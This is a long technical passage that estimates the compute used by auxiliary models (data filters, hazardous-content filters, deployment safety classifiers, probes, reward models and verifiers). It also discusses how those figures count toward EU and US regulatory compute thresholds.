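The developers started from FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of lightly cleaned web text. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a short justification for each score. (*EngGPT2* (2026) gives 450,000 labels for the same dataset, which makes no real difference to the estimate.) The developers then trained a single output layer on top of an existing, frozen encoder of about 110 million parameters, which turns a page into a vector. They trained on 410,000 of the labels for 20 passes and used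 the other 50,000 for testing. The classifier then scored all of FineWeb, and the developers kept pages with a score of at least 3.

The length of the labelled pages is unknown. If the large model read and wrote 1,500 tokens per page, including its instructions, and the classifier read 512 tokens per page in training, the three steps took:

- Labelling: 2 × 70 billion × 460,000 × 1,500 ≈ 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP
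- Training: 2 × 110 million × 410,000 × 512 × 20 ≈ 9 × 10^17 FLOP
- Scoring: 2 × 110 million × 15 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP

Scoring accounts for about 97 percent of the total and took several thousand times as much compute as training. The training figure uses 2 FLOP per parameter because the encoder was frozen. The developers could have cut training compute by another factor of 20 by storing each page's vector after the first pass.

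The compute used to train Llama-3-70B isn't included here. It doesn't count as inherited compute, because the classifier learned from that model's labels and didn't start from its weights.

Scoring took 6,000 H100-hours, which implies a utilisation of only 15 percent. That is plausible for a small model reading short texts, but the hardware method, which usually assumes 30 to 50 percent, would give 6.4 to 10.7 × 10^21 FLOP, two to three times too much. The true figure could also be lower than 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP if the classifier read only the beginning of long pages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), for example, truncates pages at 1,024 tokens for its German filter. The count should use the tokens the classifier read rather than all the tokens in the corpus.

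Whether 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP is a lot depends on the main model:

Filter's share = (filter parameters × tokens scored) ÷ (3 × main model's parameters × tokens trained on)

To test the filter, Penedo and colleagues trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about as much as the filter used. The same filter would have added less than 0.01 percent to the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. A filter's compute reaches 1 percent of the EU threshold only when its parameter count times the number of tokens it reads is 5 × 10^22, as when a 0.5-billion-parameter model reads 100 trillion tokens.

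The experiments behind the dataset took much more compute than the filter. Penedo and colleagues used about 80,000 H100-hours to train over 70 models so they could compare ways of cleaning the text. A provider in the EU could exclude that compute as research, as long as humans drew the conclusions.

The test also bears on whether to count the compute used to run a filter. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 46 percent for one trained on the same amount of unfiltered FineWeb. The compute used for filtering therefore very likely contributed to the model's capabilities.

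### Simpler filters and heavier labelling

Many developers use *fastText*, a much simpler classifier that averages stored vectors for a text's words and short phrases and computes a score from the average. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a well-known example, usually called the DCLM filter. Its developers took good examples from a collection of instructions and answers and from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and used ordinary web pages as bad ones, so they didn't need a large model to label pages.

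*Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) compares the two approaches on 15 trillion tokens and gives 6,000 H100-hours for a neural classifier and 1,000 hours on an 80-CPU machine for fastText. Its fastText classifier uses 256-number vectors and phrases of up to three words, so each word requires about 770 additions. That is around 10^16 FLOP for the whole corpus, some 300,000 times less than the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The processors spend most of their time splitting text and fetching vectors from memory. Even if each of the 80 CPUs had performed 10 billion countable operations a second for all 1,000 hours, the total would be 2.9 × 10^18 operations.

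The other cleaning steps add little to this. *FLUX* (2026) measures the DCLM and FineWeb pipelines at about 300 CPU-hours per terabyte of raw crawl and a newer pipeline at 47. At 300 CPU-hours per terabyte and the same speed per processor, ten petabytes would take about 10^20 operations. Most of these would be integer operations, which the EU count excludes.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes a 24-trillion-token collection of 23.6 billion pages, each labelled in twelve categories, such as subject, type of page and depth of reasoning. Essential AI used a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to label 104.6 million pages. It then fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 82 billion tokens of labelled pages and used it to label the rest.

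The large model wrote 791 tokens per page on average. If the labelled pages were of average length, about 1,000 tokens, labelling the sample took at least 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning took about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, and labelling the full collection with the small model took 2.5 × 10^22. The sample was so large that labelling it took about a third of the total compute, compared with 3 percent for FineWeb-Edu. Essential AI's tests suggest it could have stopped much earlier, because training on 12 billion tokens gave similar agreement with reference labels.

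Essential AI found that, with the same instructions and output length, the small model processed only 3.6 times as many pages per second as the large one, despite having 64 times fewer parameters. Anyone who infers a small model's compute from chip-hours should expect errors as large as this gap. Cutting the output from 791 to 51 tokens increased throughput another tenfold. The full run took about 90,000 hours on AMD's MI300X, at only around 6 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak of about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

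The compute used for classification depends on the number of classifiers as well as their size. *Repetition over Diversity* uses three separate models to score coherence, information value and educational quality, so the text passes through a network three times. Essential AI's model produces all twelve labels in one pass. Nvidia retrained the FineWeb-Edu classifier on labels from a different large model and used it in a group of classifiers for another dataset, according to Nvidia's *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier*. The count should include the compute for every classifier in such a group.

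Some pipelines now use language models to clean pages as well as score them. *DataOrchestra* (2026) describes one in which a model first selects the treatment each page needs. The paper applies the usual forward-pass formula to every pass, including those that only select the next step. This is the right method for any such pipeline. If the cleaned text is not public, the passes that rewrite it probably fall under the EU's explicit rule on synthetic data, and the case for counting them is clearer than it is for a filter.

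### Filters for hazardous content

A developer may also filter text to keep a model from learning about a particular subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about certain risky areas of biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, and published the compute for each step.

The filtering pipeline first uses only a text search to check each document against a list of about 6,000 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms pass without further checks. The rest, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents, go to a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-large, a classifier with 395 million parameters.

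| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Labelling pages with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.5 × 10^19 |
| Generating synthetic examples | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| Training the classifier | 6.1 × 10^18 |
| Filtering the pretraining text | 6.9 × 10^19 |
| Filtering the text for the final training phase | 7.8 × 10^18 |
| Total | 2.6 × 10^20 |

Preparation took 70 percent of the compute here, the reverse of FineWeb-Edu, because the word list meant the classifier didn't have to process most of the text, and the main model trained on only 550 billion tokens. Preparation compute doesn't grow with the corpus, so filtering 15 trillion tokens in the same way would bring the total to about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, with more than 90 percent going to filtering.

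O'Brien and colleagues give the total as 0.83 percent of training compute. In one place they attribute this figure to running the classifier, but their breakdown shows that it covers the whole pipeline and that running the classifier took about 0.25 percent. Their figure for training compute counts the operations the hardware performed, which came to 8.32 FLOP per parameter per token. This is higher than the usual 6 mainly because the software repeated some calculations to save memory. The European Commission lets providers leave out these repeated calculations. With a factor of 6, the pipeline's share rises to about 1.2 percent.

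Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report similar work at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several classifiers, from word matching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. Claude was the most accurate on their test documents, scoring 0.96 out of 1, but running it on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute. They used a fine-tuned small model instead, which scored 0.94. Adding Claude as a second check on what the small model flagged made the trained model's results slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how many FLOP the filtering used.

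Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model without losing related biology by filtering individual tokens from its training data. Their final classifier combines two small networks, one reading forwards and the other backwards. They pretrained both from scratch because small networks trained on suitable text beat a larger general-purpose one. That pretraining counts towards the classifier's training compute.

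The paper lists the classifier at 224 million parameters. Running it over the training text of the paper's largest main model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, would take about 4 percent of that model's training compute, or 8 percent if 224 million is the size of each network. The share would be negligible for a frontier model.

Token filtering can also lead a developer to miscount the main model's own tokens. In one version, the unwanted tokens stay in the text as context for the main model, but the training loss excludes its predictions of them. The network still processes these tokens, so a developer who counts only the tokens included in the loss would underreport the training compute.

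The table compares the three filters with enough published detail for a breakdown. The labelling column for *Deep Ignorance* includes the synthetic examples.

| Filter | Labelling | Training the classifier | Running it | Total | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 0.11 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10^20 | 9 × 10^17 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3.4 × 10^21 | 0.03% |
| Essential-Web, 0.5 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 0.4% |
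| *Deep Ignorance*, 0.4 billion | 1.8 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^18 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 2.6 × 10^20 | 0.003% |

In the EU, the compute in the first two columns is probably exempt because the labels exist only to train an auxiliary model, like the text that other language models wrote for POLAR. If so, a provider using a filter like Essential AI's on its own private crawl would count about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP and leave out 1.2 × 10^22.

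### Selection by a reference model's loss

All the filters described so far rate a page without taking into account what the main model already knows. Other methods compare the main model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, with the loss of a *reference model* trained beforehand on material the developer considers good. (The reference model in PPO is different; it is used to limit how far the main model drifts.) If the main model predicts a passage badly and the reference model predicts it well, the passage probably contains something worth learning. Rho-1, a 2024 method for language models, selects tokens this way, and JEST, from the same year, selects groups of images with captions.

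*Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) lists two uses of compute in the token-level version, training the reference model and then running one forward pass through each model. The paper describes training as the larger of the two, which makes sense for the small fine-tuning datasets it covers. With pretraining data, the forward passes can easily take more compute.

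The amount of added compute depends on what the developer selects. Suppose the main model has N parameters and the reference model a tenth as many. If the developer selects tokens, the main model processes all the text anyway, so getting its loss takes no extra compute and the reference model adds only 0.2N FLOP per token to the usual 6N. If the developer selects whole examples, the main model has to process candidates that it will never train on. Scoring five candidates for each one kept takes 5 × (2N + 0.2N), or 11N FLOP per token kept, of which 10N comes from the main model's own forward passes. That nearly triples the compute for the stage, and a count based on parameters and training tokens would omit all 11N.

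There is a stronger case for counting this kind of selection than for counting an ordinary filter, because the scores depend on the main model's current state. Erben and colleagues leave out most filtering but would include this kind of selection.

*DAiSy* (2026) describes a lower-compute way to choose data during training and tests it on a model with 124 million parameters. On some training steps, the method calculates how useful the current examples are for a chosen goal, which adds 19.9 percent to the compute of those steps. Updating the goal adds 0.59 percent on average. A very small model learns to predict usefulness from a stored vector for each example, and then picks the next examples. Predicting takes one multiplication of 769 numbers per candidate, a negligible amount of compute.

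The breakdown assigns no compute to loading the stored vectors, but a network had to produce them. An encoder with 110 million parameters would have used 2.2 × 10^8 FLOP per token, a quarter of what the 124-million-parameter model needs to train on a token. Anyone counting the compute for a similar method should check for this step, though it would add little to the total for a main model a thousand times larger.

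### Classifiers that screen a deployed model

Safety classifiers range from a few thousand parameters to over a hundred billion. Many are ordinary language models fine-tuned to label messages as safe or unsafe. Meta's first Llama Guard had 7 billion parameters, and Google's ShieldGemma comes in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work more like generative verifiers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they read a written policy along with the message and reason about whether the message breaks it, so a developer can change the policy without retraining. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and isn't given the policy. OpenAI fine-tuned the two versions from its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI, the larger has 117 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active, and the smaller has 21 billion,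 with 3.6 billion active. The larger version would use about 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP to read 2,000 tokens of policy and message and write 500 tokens.

Most of the compute for a classifier that screens use can come after release. In a hypothetical example, a developer fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model with three passes over 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, which takes 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The classifier then processes a trillion tokens of traffic a day. This takes 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP daily and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, about four million times as much as the fine-tuning. After 45 days, the total compute for running the classifier exceeds even the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP used to train its base model on 15 trillion tokens. If the main model has 100 billion active parameters and processes the same tokens, the classifier adds 8 percent to the compute for serving users.

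Published overheads are about this large or larger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers added 23 percent to the compute for running the model. Anthropic trains these classifiers on synthetic examples written to match a list of what is and isn't allowed. In the version the paper uses for comparison, one classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, read the user's input and a smaller one read the output. Having the Haiku-sized model read both raised the compute required by about half.

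They then reduced the compute by having a model a third as large check all the traffic and pass about 10 percent of it to the full-size classifier. Together with newer base models and more efficient software, this cut the compute by a factor of 5.4. The small model accounted for 77 percent of the remaining compute because it read everything, so a developer who based an estimate on the escalated conversations alone would miss most of the total.

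The second saving came from *linear probes*. A probe takes a weighted sum, with learned weights, of numbers the main model has already computed inside its layers. The new system used a probe as the first check and a probe combined with a separate classifier as the second. It needed over 40 times less compute than the Haiku-sized classifier that processed everything. If the original 23 percent is a fair starting point, the overhead rose to about 35 percent, then fell to 6 percent and finally to below 1 percent. These conversions are rough because the successive systems did not all protect the same main model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses the same arrangement, in which probes that need little compute run before a language model that needs more.

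Running a probe on 10,000 activations from each of 100 layers takes 2 million FLOP per token, a hundred-thousandth of what a 100-billion-parameter model uses to process the same token. Training the probe takes more compute than its size suggests, because the main model has to process the training examples. A million conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly all of it in the main model. This training doesn't change the main model's weights, so it has the same status as training any other safety classifier.

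OpenAI writes that safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of "total compute" in some of its launches. This almost certainly refers to compute for running products, not for training models, so adding 16 percent to a model's training compute would be a mistake. The passage concerns Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, and describes how OpenAI starts a launch with strict policies and relatively heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks. The 16 percent is also the top of a range, and OpenAI doesn't define the total. If the total is all the compute used to serve users, safety reasoning increased the compute for serving users by up to 19 percent.

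### The same classifier in different jobs

Anthropic developed constitutional classifiers to screen use, and Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a small one to filter pretraining data. OpenAI says its safeguard models can also label content for purposes other than safety. When a classifier is moved from one job to another, its weights and compute formula stay the same, but what a developer has to report changes.

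The table applies the EU guidelines to the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter classifier. Every entry in the last column is an inference, since the guidelines don't mention classifiers.

| Use of the classifier | Tokens | FLOP | Toward the main model's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own fine-tuning | 30 million | 1.4 × 10^18 | Probably not counted |
| Screening users' traffic for a year | 365 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 | Probably not counted |
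| Scoring finished answers in a safety evaluation | 1 billion | 1.6 × 10^19 | Probably not counted |
| Scoring rollouts as a reward | 100 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | Probably counted |
| Choosing the best pages from a private crawl | 15 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | Probably counted |
| Removing only hazardous pages from that crawl | 15 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | Probably not counted |

The largest amount of compute doesn't count, which fits the Frontier Model Forum's treatment of a safety filter as a separate model. The last two rows involve the same operations, but their counted totals differ by 2.4 percent of the EU threshold. That difference depends on the claim that removing hazardous text does not improve capability, the same condition Casper and colleagues attach to their exemption for risk-reducing work.

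That claim is usually reasonable but can be hard to prove. In *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1 percent on four tests of general ability, and the filtered versions scored between 55.5 and 57.9. These differences are small and in both directions, so they are probably due to chance or to the text that replaced the removed pages. But a developer whose filter also removes spam could see a real improvement, and would then have no good reason to leave the filter out of the compute count. It is safest to record the filter's purpose and threshold before running it, and to keep the results of a comparison with unfiltered data.

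A classifier that scores rollouts to provide a reward is an easier case, because it is a reward model like any other, even if its only purpose is to make the main model refuse dangerous requests. The developer should count the classifier's forward passes on those rollouts but not the ones it runs for users. If the same servers handle both, the developer needs to log them separately.

The hardest case arises when a safety classifier screens conversations with one model to protect users, and the developer later trains the next model on the conversations that passed. Under the Commission's general rule, compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities, whatever the developer first used it for. The classifier's passes over the conversations considered for training therefore arguably count toward the next model. A developer could answer that it would have run those passes anyway. Screening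 100 billion tokens of conversations takes only 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, so including it adds little to the total.

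## Adding up a whole pipeline

Encoders, filters and reward model training usually add a few percent or less to a frontier model's total training compute. Running the models that score rollouts can add almost nothing or half as much compute as pretraining, depending mainly on how much reinforcement learning the developer does and how much text the scoring models process for each rollout.

### The formula

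Once a developer has an estimate for each auxiliary model, one line combines them:

Addition ÷ pretraining compute = e + r(s + v)

- *e* is the compute for encoders and data filters, divided by pretraining compute.
- *r* is the compute for the main model's own reinforcement learning (writing rollouts and training on them), divided by pretraining compute.
- *s* is the compute for running the scoring models, divided by the compute for the main model's reinforcement learning.
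- *v* is the scoring models' own training compute, divided by the same amount.

The main model alone takes 1 + r in these units, so the total is 1 + r + e + r(s + v).

In the first of two hypothetical pipelines, both with e close to zero, the developer uses a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining (r = 0.1). A frozen reward model the size of the main model scores each rollout once (s = 0.25), and training it took a tenth as much compute as the reinforcement learning (v = 0.1). Scoring and reward model training together add 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.1) = 0.035, or 3.5 percent of pretraining compute.

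In the second pipeline, reinforcement learning takes half as much compute as pretraining (r = 0.5). A generative verifier the size of the main model judges each rollout twice (s = 1), and v is 0.3. This adds 0.5 × 1.3, or 65 percent of pretraining compute. The same addition is 43 percent of the main model's combined pretraining and reinforcement learning compute, and 30 percent of the full total, so a quoted percentage should state which total it refers to.

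Both values of v are high for a scorer trained separately. If pretraining took 10^25 FLOP, training the reward model would take 10^23 FLOP and training the verifier 1.5 × 10^24. WorldPM, the 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on forum votes, took at most 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek-GRM took about 2 × 10^21. If v were zero, the two additions would still be 2.5 and 50 percent, because most of the added compute goes into running the scorers.

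A developer also can't treat v as a constant, because training a reward model once takes the same compute however many rollouts it later scores. So v falls as reinforcement learning grows, unless the scorer keeps training alongside the main model. In the earlier example of a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that is trained to judge its own answers, s is 0.5 and v is 1.5.

The 3.5 percent figure is also for a method without a value model or a reference model. In the earlier PPO step, with four models of equal size, the other three models used 12 units of compute for every 8 in the main model. That makes s + v 1.5, before counting any training of the reward model, and the addition at r = 0.1 rises to 15 percent.

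The formula has no term for a model that generates training data, though generation can take more compute than any encoder. The joint essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind puts data generation for Microsoft's phi-4 at about 25 percent of its pretraining compute, and calls that an extreme case. A developer that uses such a model should add its compute as a separate item, since the EU explicitly counts the forward passes that generate the data if the data isn't public.

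### A model with partly disclosed figures

Developers seldom publish r, s and v for the same model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, an open reasoning model from 2025, is better documented than most. Nvidia has described the sizes of the model and its verifier, the batches, and how the verifier compared answers. The number of batches and the length of the texts are still assumptions, carried over from the section on verifiers.

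| Work | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 3 billion active parameters and 25 trillion tokens | 4.5 × 10^23 | 100% |
| Writing rollouts and training on them, 1,000 batches | 2.5 × 10^20 | 0.05% |
| Running the verifier on those rollouts | 6.8 × 10^20 | 0.15% |
| Training the verifier, 1,000 batches | 9 × 10^20 | 0.20% |

Here s is about 2.75 and v about 3.7, far above the values in the hypothetical verifier pipeline. The addition is still only 0.35 percent, because r for this stage is about 0.0005. Ten times as many batches of both kinds would raise the addition to 3.5 percent.

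Nano was also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that programs could check. Including it would raise r and lower s and v, but the addition would stay the same because the verifier used no extra compute. A developer who knows the scorers' compute can more simply divide it by pretraining compute, without using r. The formula is most useful for forecasts and for outsiders who know roughly how much reinforcement learning a model had but not what scored it.

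### How large r has become

Erben and colleagues cite a figure of 20 percent for post-training's share of the total compute budget of DeepSeek-R1, the open reasoning model from early 2025. Since r is measured against pretraining, this gives 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The joint essay instead puts the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, a related model, at one-fifth of its base model's pretraining compute, which gives 0.2. If R1 had used the verifier from the second hypothetical pipeline, the addition would be 32.5 percent with the first figure and 26 percent with the second. If programs had checked every answer, the addition would be close to zero in either case.

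The essay guessed that OpenAI's o1 had an r below 0.1. Both models have since been superseded. The essay also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training could not keep growing that fast for long. Even at tenfold every five months, r would rise from 0.1 to about 5 within a year.

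There is good evidence that OpenAI continued in this direction, but not of how far it went. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that the company used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. Loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 are consistent with this for o1 and o3. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a pretraining loss of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for o3. Anthropic's index of general capability rises from 127 to 149 over the same three models. If the base stays the same, every additional operation of reinforcement learning raises r, but neither source gives a value for r.

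The highest figure is for a coding model. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that the software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base, which puts r above 1. The article also mentions a 20-fold increase in reinforcement learning on the same base. If the comparison is with the previous Composer, that model's r was above 0.05. The article concludes that post-training compute now exceeds pretraining compute at frontier laboratories, but one specialised model is not enough evidence for that.

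Other recent evidence is less direct. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares complete frontier post-training now with pretraining at the start of 2023, when the resources it required were moving out of reach for most groups. This suggests that the absolute amount of resources used for post-training is growing, but pretraining has grown too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin and says the method has likely become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3. A newer model could therefore reach o3's level with a smaller r.

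A developer may disclose reinforcement learning's share of processor hours instead of its share of operations. The share of hours is usually larger, because processors spend much of reinforcement learning generating text, which they do at low utilisation. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, its main text gives 5 to 20 percent and its appendix 1 to 10 percent.

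If reinforcement learning took half as many GPU hours as pretraining on the same kind of chip, the geometric midpoint of each range would give an r of about 0.22 using the main text and 0.07 using the appendix. Using the GPU-hour ratio of 0.5 as r would therefore overestimate the auxiliary compute at least twofold.

A developer can take r from its own logs. Outsiders know little about r, so for a 2026 reasoning model they should probably try values from 0.1 to 1 and report the whole range. With the second pipeline's verifier, that range gives an addition of 13 to 130 percent.

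### The same pipeline under different rules

The table sets each model's pretraining compute at 100 and compares four ways of counting. The EU row includes the compute used to run the scorers, which is the better reading of the guidelines, though the European Commission hasn't confirmed it.

| What counts | Simple reward model | Generative verifier | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 110 | 150 | 100.1 |
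| EU guidelines | 112.5 | 200 | 100.2 |
| Everything except inherited compute | 113.5 | 215 | 100.4 |
| Everything, with inherited compute | Depends on the base | Depends on the base | About 1,170 |

A developer following the Frontier Model Forum would probably report the first row, because the Forum treats models that have never trained together as separate. But the Forum's brief doesn't cover the forward passes that a reward model runs while another model trains. A developer could reasonably count those as part of the main model's training run, and its figures would then match the EU row. A provider in the EU that reads the guidelines as exempting scoring would also report the first row.

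Moving from the narrowest count to the EU count raises the simple pipeline's total by 2.3 percent and the verifier pipeline's by a third. The dispute over running compute is therefore worth settling mainly for models with heavy verification.

When one network both answers and judges, the Forum's method can give a higher total than the EU's, reversing their order. With r = 0.1, s = 0.5 and v = 1.5, the Forum's total is 130, because there is only one model and all its training counts. The EU total is 115 if the exemption for auxiliary models covers learning to judge.

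In the last row, Nano's total rises almost twelvefold because its verifier started from a Qwen model that took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. Nvidia didn't do that pretraining. If v included inherited compute, the verifier would look about ten times as important as the model it helped to train.

The table leaves out abandoned branches of a project, which Casper and colleagues would count and which can add more compute than all the auxiliary models combined. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The last two are Chinese developers that published their spending when they went public. If the number of operations were proportional to spending, total research and development compute would be four to ten times that of the final runs. The real multiple is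 probably lower, since experiments use chips less efficiently. Much of the work also served no particular model, so it would be hard to assign to one.

### Three tolerances

Three documents allow some imprecision, for different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20 percent of training compute. The European Commission asks for an estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, differs from the true amount by no more than 30 percent of the reported figure.

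The last two limits are closer than they look, because the 20 percent is a share of the full total and the 30 percent is a share of the reported estimate. If a provider reports 100 and leaves out 30, it has omitted 23 percent of the full total of 130.

This example uses a main model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, so r is 0.25. Each row adds one item to that 10^25 FLOP total. The encoder, filter and reward-model figures are the top of the ranges given in earlier sections.

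| Item left out | FLOP | Share of the full total | Share of the reported estimate | Smallest limit that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SigLIP encoder | 2.5 × 10^22 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Largest Perception Encoder | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 5% |
| Running a filter like Essential-Web's | 2.5 × 10^22 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Training the larger POLAR reward model | 2.0 × 10^23 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5% |
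| Running an equal-sized reward model | 5 × 10^23 | 4.8% | 5% | 5%, barely |
| Equal-sized verifier, one judgement per rollout | 1 × 10^24 | 9.1% | 10% | 20% |
| The same, two judgements | 2 × 10^24 | 16.7% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, three judgements | 3 × 10^24 | 23.1% | 30% | 30%, barely |
| The same, four judgements | 4 × 10^24 | 28.6% | 40% | None |

Encoders, filters and reward-model training each fall within the strictest limit, but a generative verifier as large as the main model exceeds it, even with a single judgement. The sum of the items also has to stay within the limit. The Perception Encoder and running the reward model each pass the 5 percent test, but together they make up 8.2 percent of the total.

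More reinforcement learning changes these results. An equal-sized reward model that scores each rollout once stays under 5 percent of the total only while r is below about 0.27. A verifier that makes four judgements exceeds the 20 percent limit once r passes about 0.14. An item that was safe to ignore for one model may therefore not be safe to ignore for its successor, even if the developer scores answers the same way.

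None of the limits clearly allows a provider in the EU to leave a known item out of the total. The Forum's limit is meant for small steps inside a network, and the European Commission's is meant for cases where a provider is honestly unsure of the amounts.

Erben and colleagues' limit comes closest to allowing omissions, but its derivation is weak. Taking the geometric mean of the hardware-based and model-based counts leaves a difference of roughly 20 percent, so they set the limit there, reasoning that anything smaller is lost in measurement noise. But leaving out an item always lowers the estimate, while noise can move it in either direction.

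The errors can also accumulate. If a regulator accepted both the 20 percent omission and the 30 percent margin, a model with a true total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP could have a reported total of 9.8 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues answer that thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, but that doesn't help decide the status of a model near a threshold.

### When an auxiliary model decides the outcome

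An auxiliary model matters legally only if it uses more compute than the gap between the main model's total and the threshold. The table gives the pretraining compute at which each of the two hypothetical pipelines reaches a total of 10^25 FLOP. Every figure is ten times as large for the 10^26 threshold.

| Pipeline | Main model alone | With running of scorers | With their training too |
|---|---|---|---|
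| Simple reward model | 9.1 × 10^24 | 8.9 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Generative verifier | 6.7 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |

With the simple reward model, counting the scoring compute changes a model's status only if its pretraining compute falls in a range about 2 percent wide. With the verifier, that range is 5.0 to 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. For example, a model pretrained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP reaches 9 × 10^24 after reinforcement learning and 1.2 × 10^25 when the verifier's forward passes are included. A provider that looked only at pretraining might overestimate how much room it had.

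An encoder or a filter can also push a model over the compute threshold, but only if the model is already within a few percent of it. The provider can plan for an encoder's compute because it is fixed before the main run starts, but a verifier's compute depends on later decisions, such as how long to continue reinforcement learning and how many judgements to request.

This makes the required forecast difficult. Suppose a provider uses the second pipeline's verifier, plans for r = 0.25 and ends up at 0.5. With scoring included, the total rises from 1.5 to 2.0 times pretraining. The actual total is a third higher than the reported estimate, which is outside the European Commission's margin even though the provider counted every item correctly. It is safer to calculate before pretraining how much reinforcement learning would bring the model to the threshold, and then track reinforcement learning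 compute against that amount.

Several releases can share one base, as OpenAI's reasoning models apparently did. A new model's total includes the compute for earlier releases' reinforcement learning and scoring only if it continues from their weights instead of starting again from the base. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that when several variants of one base exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best of them in a given period, such as six months. The best variant may not have used the most compute, so the reported total might not be the highest.

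**The 10^26 threshold.** The newest disclosure concerns the 10^26 FLOP threshold used in California and New York. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above the threshold, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

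The reports of the disclosure don't mention reward models or verifiers, which could matter for some models. If a Claude model had the same proportions as the second pipeline, and its own pretraining and reinforcement learning took more than 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, counting the verifier's forward passes would put it over the threshold. Counting the verifier's training as well would lower that figure to 7.0 × 10^25. A model that used "considerably less" would stay below the threshold under any of these counts. It is unclear whether California's law includes a verifier at all (see the earlier section on rules).

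Moving the threshold would change which models are affected. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many older models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked regulators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most frontier models would be so far above 10^25 that the treatment of their verifiers would make no difference. The close cases would be smaller models, including ones that combine a modest base model with a lot of reinforcement learning.

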